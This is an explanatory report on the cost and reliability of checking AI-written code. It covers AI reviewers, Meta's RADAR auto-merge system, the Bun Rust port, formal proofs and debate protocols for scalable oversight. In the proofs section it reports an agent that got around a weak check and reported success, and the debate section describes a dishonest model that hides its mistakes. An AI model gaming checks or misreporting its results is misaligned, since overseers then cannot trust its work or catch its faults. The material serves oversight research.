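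Anthropic's review service takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 per pull request, according to the developer news site daily.dev. That is roughly 160 to 260 times the cost of an Opus review at medium effort in Shen and colleagues' study, though the pull requests are probably larger than the study's patches. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of work. If 16.7% of patches are wrong and each wrong patch accepted wastes four hours, the review pays for itself if it catches at least 30% of the wrong patches. If the nine-cent Opus review had already removed the wrong patches it could detect, the $20 review would have to catch about 55% of the rest.

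### Meta's system for skipping human review

Meta goes further and lets some changes join its main code without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which Meta built because its developers were producing code faster than reviewers could read it. Over a year, lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

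RADAR works in six stages, and a change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer:

1. **Authorship.** RADAR identifies whether a person, an AI agent or a fixed script wrote the change. Changes from a script that Meta has already approved skip the risk score and the AI review.
2. **Eligibility.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial reporting rules and code that needs additional reviews. Meta's AI agents follow standard instructions called runbooks. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and have had few of its changes undone or rejected.
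3. **Risk score.** A model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Meta (2025) describes it as a version of its Llama language model trained for this task. By default, a person's change must rank among the safest 5%. An AI agent's change must rank among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its runbook has a strong record.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into categories, such as removing unused code or adding tests. It accepts the change only if every part is in a safe category, it finds no sign of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
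5. **Deterministic checks.** The change must pass automatic checks whose results do not depend on a model's judgment.
6. **Merging.** An AI agent's change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge a qualifying change immediately and have someone review it afterwards. If the change meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review at all.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and handled up to 25,000 in a day. Developers undid the changes it reviewed at one-third the rate of other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

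These comparisons are weak evidence of how well the AI reviews code, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would contain the other 40% of incident-causing changes, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, regardless of who reviewed it. RADAR's thresholds are stricter than this, and it also excludes sensitive code and runbooks with a poor record.

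The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. Some of those may have gone to a human reviewer or never been merged. If RADAR merged all the changes that were later undone or caused incidents, its merged changes would have been undone at about 54% of the rate for other changes, instead of 33%. They would have caused incidents at about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, instead of 1/50.

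A fairer test would send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. They report that experts who examined each incident did not think a human reviewer would have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence that skipping human review did little harm, but the experts were judging in hindsight.

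Meta has relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The paper reports that safety did not get worse but gives only combined rates, so readers cannot compare the rates before and after the threshold was relaxed. RADAR recently approved about 60% of eligible changes.

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". No time can fall by more than 100%, and the paper does not give the actual times. DX, a company that measures developer productivity, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which would be a reduction of about 70%. If human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, the reduction would be about 77%. Median time waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Both comparisons are with human-reviewed changes, which were probably harder on average.

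The web-hosting company Vercel uses a simpler version of this approach. A Gemini model reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Changes to areas such as payments, authentication and security always need a human reviewer, while changes to areas such as documentation and styling may not. In the company's largest repository, 58% of pull requests merge without human review.

### Do the writer and reviewer share blind spots?

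An AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the patch. If both misread "median" as "average", for instance, the reviewer would approve a patch that computes the mean. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are prone to making the same mistakes because they share training data and methods. Without a written specification, the reviewer also has no independent statement of what the code should do.

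In a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. That catches false alarms, but not faults the reviewer doesn't flag.

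Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 47% of wrong patches. Both will accept about 22% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 47% if they always make the same mistakes.

The results from Shen and colleagues fall between these extremes. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches (38%). If their mistakes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 13 (24%). A team that rejected every patch either model rejected would reduce false acceptances from 47% with Opus alone to 38%, but it would also reject between 4 and 6 of the 35 correct patches instead of 2. Shared training may not explain all of the overlap, because some faults are harder for any reviewer to find and some labels are doubtful.

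Having the same model vote several times may help even less. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, and no verdict changed. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

### Does a different model help?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model from another company finds different errors. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). If the two models had found errors independently, at the rates they achieved alone, they would have found about 96 together.

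The mixed pair may have found the extra errors because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model. On 29 of the pieces, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the code alone, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on a score that combines missed errors and false alarms. The exact figures are uncertain because Song could not verify the original records of the Claude reviews, and because a program decided which comments matched the planted errors.

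The reviewer's ability relative to the writer's can matter more than whether they are different models. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, then either the same model or the other one read it and submitted a final version without running any code.

| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after review by Claude | Passed after review by GPT-5.5 |
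|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing solutions and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 fixed only 3 of Claude's and broke 13. In one problem, which asked for the median of a moving window of numbers, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working solution with a more complicated one that failed. A reviewer that could run tests, or one that could comment on the code but not edit it, might have broken fewer working solutions.

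GPT-5.5 also improved its own solutions by reviewing them, so a review can help even when the same model wrote the code. But when a stronger model is available, it may be better to have it write the code than review it. Claude working alone passed slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44).

Commercial reviewers can differ much more in what they flag. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 real pull requests. Together they flagged 617 locations, and 93.4% of those were flagged by just one tool. Osmani recommends running two reviewers that work differently, but the low overlap does not prove that the tools catch different faults, because tools that mostly raised unrelated false alarms would also overlap little.

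### Discussion, voting and independent evidence

Letting reviewers see one another's conclusions could help them correct mistakes, but it could also make them less independent. Song describes an earlier pilot in which one model checked another's work and a third supervised them. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and agreed with them. In a separate test, a model that reviewed the same work twice in one session did significantly worse than one that started a new session.

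*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) studies a related approach, in which a model sees another model's list of findings before reviewing the code again. The paper withdraws its positive result after correcting its statistics. It also cites a study of 2,880 scenarios that compared using different models with using different sources of evidence. When different models voted on the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. The choice of sources made a difference of 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for the choice of models.

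Those scenarios were not ordinary code reviews, so the percentages may not apply here. But the same problem arises when several models review only a patch and its author's tests, which may repeat the author's mistake. A specification or a test written by someone else gives the reviewers a way to notice the mistake.

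## When is checking code much cheaper than writing it?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Dividing by each prime number in turn finds 83 on the 23rd try, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Doubling the number of digits in the factors roughly squares the number of primes to try, while long multiplication takes only about four times as many steps. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever found the factors, because the question states the whole requirement and one multiplication tests whether the factors meet it.

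Patches rarely have either advantage. Although one failing input can show that a patch is wrong, no single calculation can confirm that it is right.

The requirement is also usually incomplete. Bhati points out that benchmarks start from well-formed tasks, while companies start from partial requirements and knowledge of how the organisation works. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that builds formal models of existing software. It reports that real code rarely contains explicit invariants, and that agents often use textbook ones instead, even where a program deliberately departs from them.

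A reviewer may also have to learn what the author understood about the surrounding program. Suppose another part of the program finds the median's position with `values.index(median(values))`. This works with the original median function, which always returns an element of the list. If a patch averages the middle pair, the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] becomes 2.5, which is not in the list, and the lookup fails. A reviewer can't see this from the changed lines alone. The patch's author may have checked every use of the function, but the patch doesn't show those checks, so a careful reviewer has to repeat them. For a small change to a large program, this can take longer than writing the patch.

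Checking code can take much less effort than writing it when an older program already behaves correctly, when someone has written the requirement in logic, or when an opponent looks for the mistakes.

### Porting a program to another language

A port rewrites a program in another programming language while keeping its behaviour. Developers can therefore check the new program's output against the old program's, even for behaviour that nobody wrote down.

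Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a port of Bun, a toolkit for running, building and testing JavaScript programs. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the port alone, and it took 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier and its model Claude did the work, so this account comes from an interested party. The port had four main stages:

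1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide and then made a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each file, and two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning.
3. Up to 64 copies at a time worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
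4. Claude fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Running the test suite replaced much of the code reading that people would otherwise have done. Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. On Linux, it ran 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. Sumner did not skip or delete any tests, and confirmed that they were running.

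Sumner also read the guide, checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and compared a lot of the Rust code with the original. The port added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them all once. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to write the port by hand. Using the model cost about $165,000 at list prices.

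By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the tests had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code had put a necessary step inside an assertion, a statement that checks a condition. Zig ran that step in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes, along with the step inside it, from the release build that users run. This broke part of Bun's development server in the release build, although the debug build still worked.

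In another case, Claude had left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed an older fault, in which the code went one position past the end of a list. Claude had copied this fault from the Zig code, so comparing the port with the original could not have revealed it.

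A difference between the two versions can also be an improvement. Prisma, a database company that uses Bun in its hosting service, ran the same script on both. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 megabytes in a run of 4,096 repetitions. Someone still had to recognise that the old behaviour was a leak that shouldn't be preserved.

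Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests were good enough. Kelley (2026) argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the same suite had missed all the bugs Sumner gave as the reason for leaving Zig, so it is a poor basis for trusting a million new lines. Kelley had fallen out with Bun's team, but the objection is a good one, because a passing suite is weak evidence that a program has no memory errors. To guard against those errors, Sumner relied partly on Rust's compiler, which gives weaker protection in the 4% of the code inside blocks marked `unsafe`.

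The suite was better at detecting careless translation. When the project's servers first ran it on the port, 972 of about 4,200 test files failed. A port also only needs to be no worse than the original, which is an easier standard to meet than correctness. The 19 regressions show that the suite missed some differences. More may have appeared later, because Sumner counted them before the first stable release, which *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced that August.

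Checking took little effort partly because Bun's developers had already written the tests. Developers can't check most bug fixes against an old program in the same way, because a fix is supposed to change what the program does. They can still compare the fixed program with the old version on inputs that the fix should not affect, as in Sarker and Lahiri's method for security patches, but someone has to decide which inputs those are.

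### Proving that a program meets a specification

A formal specification states in logic what a program must do on every valid input. A proof shows, step by step, that a program meets the specification. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule.

A proof can take years to find, but a computer can check it quickly. This is the same advantage as in the factoring example, except that a proof can establish a claim about every input. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) emphasises that the result of the check does not depend on who wrote the code, so a checked proof is as good from an AI agent as from a person.

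This method has remained rare because proofs take so much work to write. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in 2009 that its design and programming took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including work on reusable tools. At that rate, proving a program the size of Bun would take over 1,200 person-years.

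AI is reducing the effort of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies handwritten proofs as the main obstacle to verified software. It reports that general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, get better results than the specialised proof-writing systems researchers built around language models. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a collection of security software that agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The proofs rule out whole classes of faults, including memory errors.

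Large programs are harder because a proof about one function may rely on facts about several others, so changing one function can invalidate proofs throughout the program. *Vero* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent has to write the code for a whole repository in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and prove that it meets the specifications. On the harder tasks, agents made changes that broke existing proofs or stopped other files from compiling. These failures waste time, but they do not cause false acceptances, because the checker rejects broken proofs.

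### A valid proof of an incomplete specification

A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may leave out part of what people want. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that no number in the output is greater than the next one:

out[i] ≤ out[i + 1], for every i from 0 to len(out) − 2

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof is short and valid, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers that could be out of order. The table shows what happens to the input [2, 1, 2] as the specification gains conditions.

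| Conditions in the specification | An output that meets them |
|---|---|
| The numbers are in order | [] |
| They are in order, and the output is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| As above, and the output contains the same set of values as the input | [1, 1, 2] |
| They are in order, and each value occurs as often in the output as in the input | [1, 2, 2] |

Only the last specification requires the function to sort the list correctly. For other kinds of data, it would still leave questions open, such as whether two shop orders from the same day should stay in their original sequence when sorted by date. It also sets no limit on running time, so a function that takes a year to sort a hundred numbers could meet it.

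*The Prover Is the Judge* reports two faults of this kind in the agents' security software. An encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a key-derivation routine had a transposition error, yet both had passed their proofs. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success, as models sometimes do with tests. A team that relies on proofs therefore has to protect the specification and the checker's settings from the agent.

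A specification can still save a reviewer a lot of reading. A complete specification for sorting takes two lines, however long or heavily optimised the sorting function is. But larger programs need longer specifications, and someone has to write them. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning an informal request into the right specification.

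Agents can write specifications too, but then someone has to check them. *Verus-SpecGym* checks them with hidden tests, so a wrong specification could pass, just as a wrong patch can, if the tests miss the error. *Specula* found that when agents modelled existing systems, they often left out important behaviour and allowed situations that could never occur.

### Letting two models argue

Researchers in AI safety have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a judge can settle a dispute about a very long computation by checking a single step. In the simplest version:

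1. Model A does the computation and writes down every step.
2. Model B names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, B wins. Otherwise A wins.

Suppose A adds up a million numbers and writes down the running total each time. On one line it writes 8,120 + 7 = 8,137. B repeats the sum, finds this line and points it out to the judge, who only has to do one addition. A cannot hide the mistake by making the later lines agree with it, because if the final total is wrong, at least one line doesn't follow from the line before. If every line is right, B has no mistake to point out and loses.

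For a computation with T steps, each model's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, but the judge's work grows only with log T. Log T is about the number of binary digits needed to identify a step, which is 20 for a million steps and 30 for a billion. The judge must also be able to question separate copies of the models that cannot coordinate their answers.

Without separate copies, the models can find the step they disagree on by repeatedly halving the computation. In each round, A describes the state of the computation at the midpoint, and B chooses the half it disputes. About 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one. This is more work for the judge, because a description of the program's state can be long.

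Some steps can be questions that people answer, such as whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. People may disagree, so A estimates what share of them would say yes. If B disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people only that question. The sample can be small if slight errors in such estimates hardly affect the final result. If they could change it a lot, the judge needs many more answers, and the method may not save any work.

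B could name an input on which a patch fails. The judge would then run the program on that input and decide whether the output is wrong. Bun's AI reviewers did something similar when they looked for reasons to reject a change. One pointed out that the new code would free memory while another library was still using it, and that the library would then free it again. When a reviewer describes a fault this precisely, someone can confirm it by reading a few lines.

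### Why debate may fail

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies only to computations that a person could, in principle, check in full from a written record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this record can be far too long for a model to produce, even when there is a short version that another model could follow.

Debate also needs a capable opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that debate assumes the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. Shen and colleagues' study showed that current AI reviewers often fail at B's task of finding the fault. If B finds no fault, the judge can't conclude that there is none.

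A dishonest model can also make its mistake very hard to find. To avoid writing out a long computation, A might split its claim into smaller claims, split those again, and let B choose which to dispute. B may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which smaller claim is false. If one of a thousand claims is false and B can only guess, it has a 0.1% chance of picking that claim. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a dishonest model could quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute.

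This problem remains a serious obstacle. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns in its research agenda that honesty can be "intractably harder than deception" in some forms of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a protocol that avoids the problem among the things researchers still need. One candidate is prover-estimator debate, but according to UK AISI's list of open problems, it gives up counterarguments, and its guarantee that a true claim can succeed depends on the prover estimating probabilities accurately.

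Chen and colleagues remove the opponent. In one of their methods, a single model does the computation and the judge checks a random sample of the answers the computation relied on. This works if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small share of those answers are wrong. If a cheating model had to falsify at least 1% of the answers to change the result, 500 random checks would miss every false answer less than 1% of the time. They also cite a proof that no single-model method can work for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

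Code is often fragile enough that one bad line can break it. The placeholder in Bun's port was a single wrong value in about a million lines, and a reviewer who read 500 lines at random would have had about a 0.05% chance of seeing it. Random checks work better for questions that someone can ask several times, such as a matter of opinion put to many people, than for finding one bad line.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies in which judges were more accurate with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges but gave AI judges no consistent benefit. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy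 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### What people still have to decide

All three methods reduce the amount of code that a person has to read, but none can determine what the program is supposed to do. A faithful port of the original median function would still return 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so comparing the two versions would not reveal the bug. A proof could show that the function returns the upper of the two middle values, but someone would have to notice that the specification should have required their average. In a debate, the models might disagree only about whether the function should return 3, and the judge would need to know what the project requires.

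The methods differ in when a person has to make such decisions. In a port, they arise mainly where the two versions behave differently. A formal specification requires someone to make them in advance, including for cases that may never occur. In a debate, the judge sees only what the models dispute, so the judge may never see a misunderstanding that both models share.

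## Is the cost of oversight growing faster than AI's ability to write code?

AI's ability to write code has grown very quickly. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by AI rose from about a third in August 2024 to 96% in July 2026, so the benchmark has little room left to show further progress. The Bun port, in which Claude wrote a million lines in 11 days, gives a better idea of how much code AI can write.

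Benchmark scores and review times have no common unit, so nobody can compare their growth directly. Money and working hours do allow a comparison, but the answer depends on whether one measures checking per line, per accepted change, or as a share of all the work. Suppose a team makes 100-line changes, first by hand and then with an agent. The agent writes code much more cheaply, but reviewers reject one in five of its changes.

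| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to write a change | $60 | $5 |
| Cost to review a change | $20 | $20 |
| Changes accepted | All | 4 in 5 |
| Checking cost per line | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Checking cost per accepted change | $20 | $25 |
| Checking's share of the total cost | 25% | 80% |
| Total cost per accepted change | $80 | $31.25 |

The cost of checking a line has not changed, but the cost of checking per accepted change has risen by a quarter, and the share of work spent on checking has more than tripled. The team is still much better off because the total cost of an accepted change has fallen by more than half.

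Estimating the cost per line requires data on how people read code changes, while estimating the cost per accepted change and checking's share requires studies of labour and finished work inside companies. Economic models help explain why that share might keep growing. All three measures fall when reviewers stop reading carefully, so a drop is an improvement only if reviewers still catch as many faults.

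### The cost of checking a line

At 500 lines an hour and $100 an hour, reading code costs 20 cents a line. Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, which comes to about 60 cents a line at the same hourly rate. Claude's work cost about 16 cents a line, including several rounds of AI review and repair. Reading a line would therefore have gone from a third of the cost of writing it to more than the full cost, only because writing became cheaper. Translation is easier than designing new software, so the ratio may be less extreme in other projects.

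AI review costs far less than human review. If a person takes two minutes to read a 17-line fix, the review costs $3.40. In Shen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed patches for about nine cents each, but it accepted nearly half of the wrong ones, and the study had no human reviewers for comparison.

Reviewers may also put less effort into each line simply because they read less carefully. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. The typical pull request grew from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026. Reviewers gave each line in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines about a quarter of the attention they gave lines in mid-sized ones. In the same repositories, the share of approvals without comment rose by 8.5 percentage points, to 62%. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, but 509 of the approvals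 came faster than anyone could have read the change. Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to prevent such approvals, so it benefits if reviews look careless.

### What happened to review at 655 firms

The best evidence on the cost per accepted change comes from Chen and Stratton, who used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records include code changes, reviews and tasks listed in the task tracker Jira. Firms began using coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare what happened after a firm adopted them with what happened over the same months at firms that hadn't. The comparison is fair if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

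Chen and Stratton revised their paper in November 2026, and *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new figures.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data collected until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | No significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significance |

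The new estimate of the gain in completed tasks is higher than the upper bound in the August version. This may mean that completed tasks are starting to catch up with the extra code, but it may also reflect a change in the set of firms between versions.

The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. This mostly measures delay, because a pull request can stay open for days even if someone reviews it in ten minutes. Chen and Stratton estimated labour, which is more useful for measuring cost, and found that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

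Dividing these figures by the growth in output gives the labour behind each unit of work, if all the percentages describe the same firms and period:

| | Coding labour | Review labour |
|---|---|---|
| Per pull request | −43% | +6% |
| Per completed task | −32% | +26% |

Review therefore takes only slightly more labour per pull request, but about a quarter more per completed task, because firms now need more pull requests to finish each task. If agents had no real effect on the number of completed tasks, review labour per task would have risen by the full 43%.

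Review's share of the work also rose, but the size of the rise depends on where it started. If review took 20% of the time that firms spent on coding and review together, its share would have risen to about 32%, and total labour per completed task would have fallen by about 20%. If people moved from coding to review and the combined time stayed the same, review's share must have started at about 34% and risen to 49%, and total labour per task would have fallen by 12%. In both cases people spend more time reviewing each completed task but less time on the task overall. These figures exclude what the firms paid for the agents.

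### Did the extra review catch more faults?

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If each developer also submitted 35.7% more pull requests, there were about a quarter fewer bug reports per pull request, possibly because reviewers caught the additional faults. Lines per pull request rose by only about 6%, while comments per change rose by 38.6%, so reviewers wrote about 31% more comments per line. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests were no larger. This suggests that agents' first drafts needed more correction.

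Woodruff had expected most teams to approve AI code without reading it properly, but withdrew that claim after seeing the results. Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay to have their engineering work analysed may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor guide to serious failures in running software. Bugs can also take months to surface, so recent changes may contain some that nobody has reported yet.

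Reviews can take longer even if AI code is no harder to check. An engineer interviewed for the study said that AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Under a rule like this, even good changes have to wait for the few people who can approve them.

Hiring more reviewers may not shorten the review queue quickly. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. New reviewers have to learn a program before they can judge changes to it well, so review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the software.

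Chen and Stratton used their model to project output to 2031. Output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review does not speed up, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Over five years, these increases average roughly 10% and 35% a year. The projections' reliability depends on the model, and firms may well change how they review code before 2031.

### A company that read less

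Some companies respond to the extra code by reading less of it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
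|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an automatic tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on nearly halved. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

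The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that the company avoided an obvious decline in quality, but developers usually reverse a change only when they notice a serious problem soon after merging it. He and colleagues could not tell how much the added code was worth. Pull requests per developer doubled in the raw figures, but they attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI and warn that developers chose when and how much to use AI.

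AI itself became a noticeable cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Spending per pull request rose roughly 12-fold to about $19, the cost of about 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Some of this growth came from developers moving from Cursor, which the figures exclude, so total spending on AI tools rose by less.

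Evidence from vendors is more alarming. Osmani quotes figures in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the median review took 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review, but warns that the companies behind such reports sell products to teams with these problems. Chen and Stratton's results deserve more weight because they compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted agents. Their data do not include production incidents, so they cannot rule out an increase in incidents.

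Developers often see review as the main constraint. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit's sponsorship is a reason for caution here too.

### From lines of code to released software

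The same gap between code and finished work appears in open-source software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They used a matched event study, which lines developers up by the date on which they adopted an AI tool:

1. They found the week in which each developer first used the tool.
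2. They matched that developer with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier and never adopted it. Using the earlier year made it less likely that the comparison group was using AI unnoticed.
3. They measured each person's activity relative to their own average over the 11 weeks before that date.
4. They compared the two for 30 weeks afterwards.

The table shows the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while an interactive agent edits files and runs commands under the developer's supervision.

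| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

The 741% is an average of each developer's percentage increase, so someone who goes from one line to ten counts as much as someone who goes from a thousand to ten thousand. It does not mean that the developers together wrote over eight times as much code. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, compared with 62% among the most active.

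Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people adopt tools just as they are about to get busy, which would make any tool seem effective. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, were briefly more active but showed no lasting gain. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits. Interactive agents had a much larger effect, which grew after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

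### How unlimited code can produce only 26% more

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of work combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review. The result depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

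If σ is zero, the inputs go together in fixed proportions. A bicycle needs two wheels and one frame, so extra wheels are useless without extra frames. If σ is very large, either input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25 for software. At that value, if code became 10% cheaper relative to review, a firm would use only about 2.5% more code for each hour of review.

Now suppose that AI multiplies the amount of code by A and that people do the same amount of review as before. The model multiplies output by

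[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of code in production. When θ is 0.5, code and review have equal weight, and a 1% increase in either one raises output by about 0.5%. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −0.75/0.25 = −3, so the formula becomes

[0.5/A³ + 0.5]^(−1/3)

As A grows, 0.5/A³ shrinks towards zero. That leaves 0.5^(−1/3), the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Unlimited code therefore raises output by at most 26%.

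| Amount of code | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 16% |
| Twice as much | 21% |
| Ten times as much | 25.9% |
| Unlimited | 26.0% |

Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. After that, extra code mostly waits for review.

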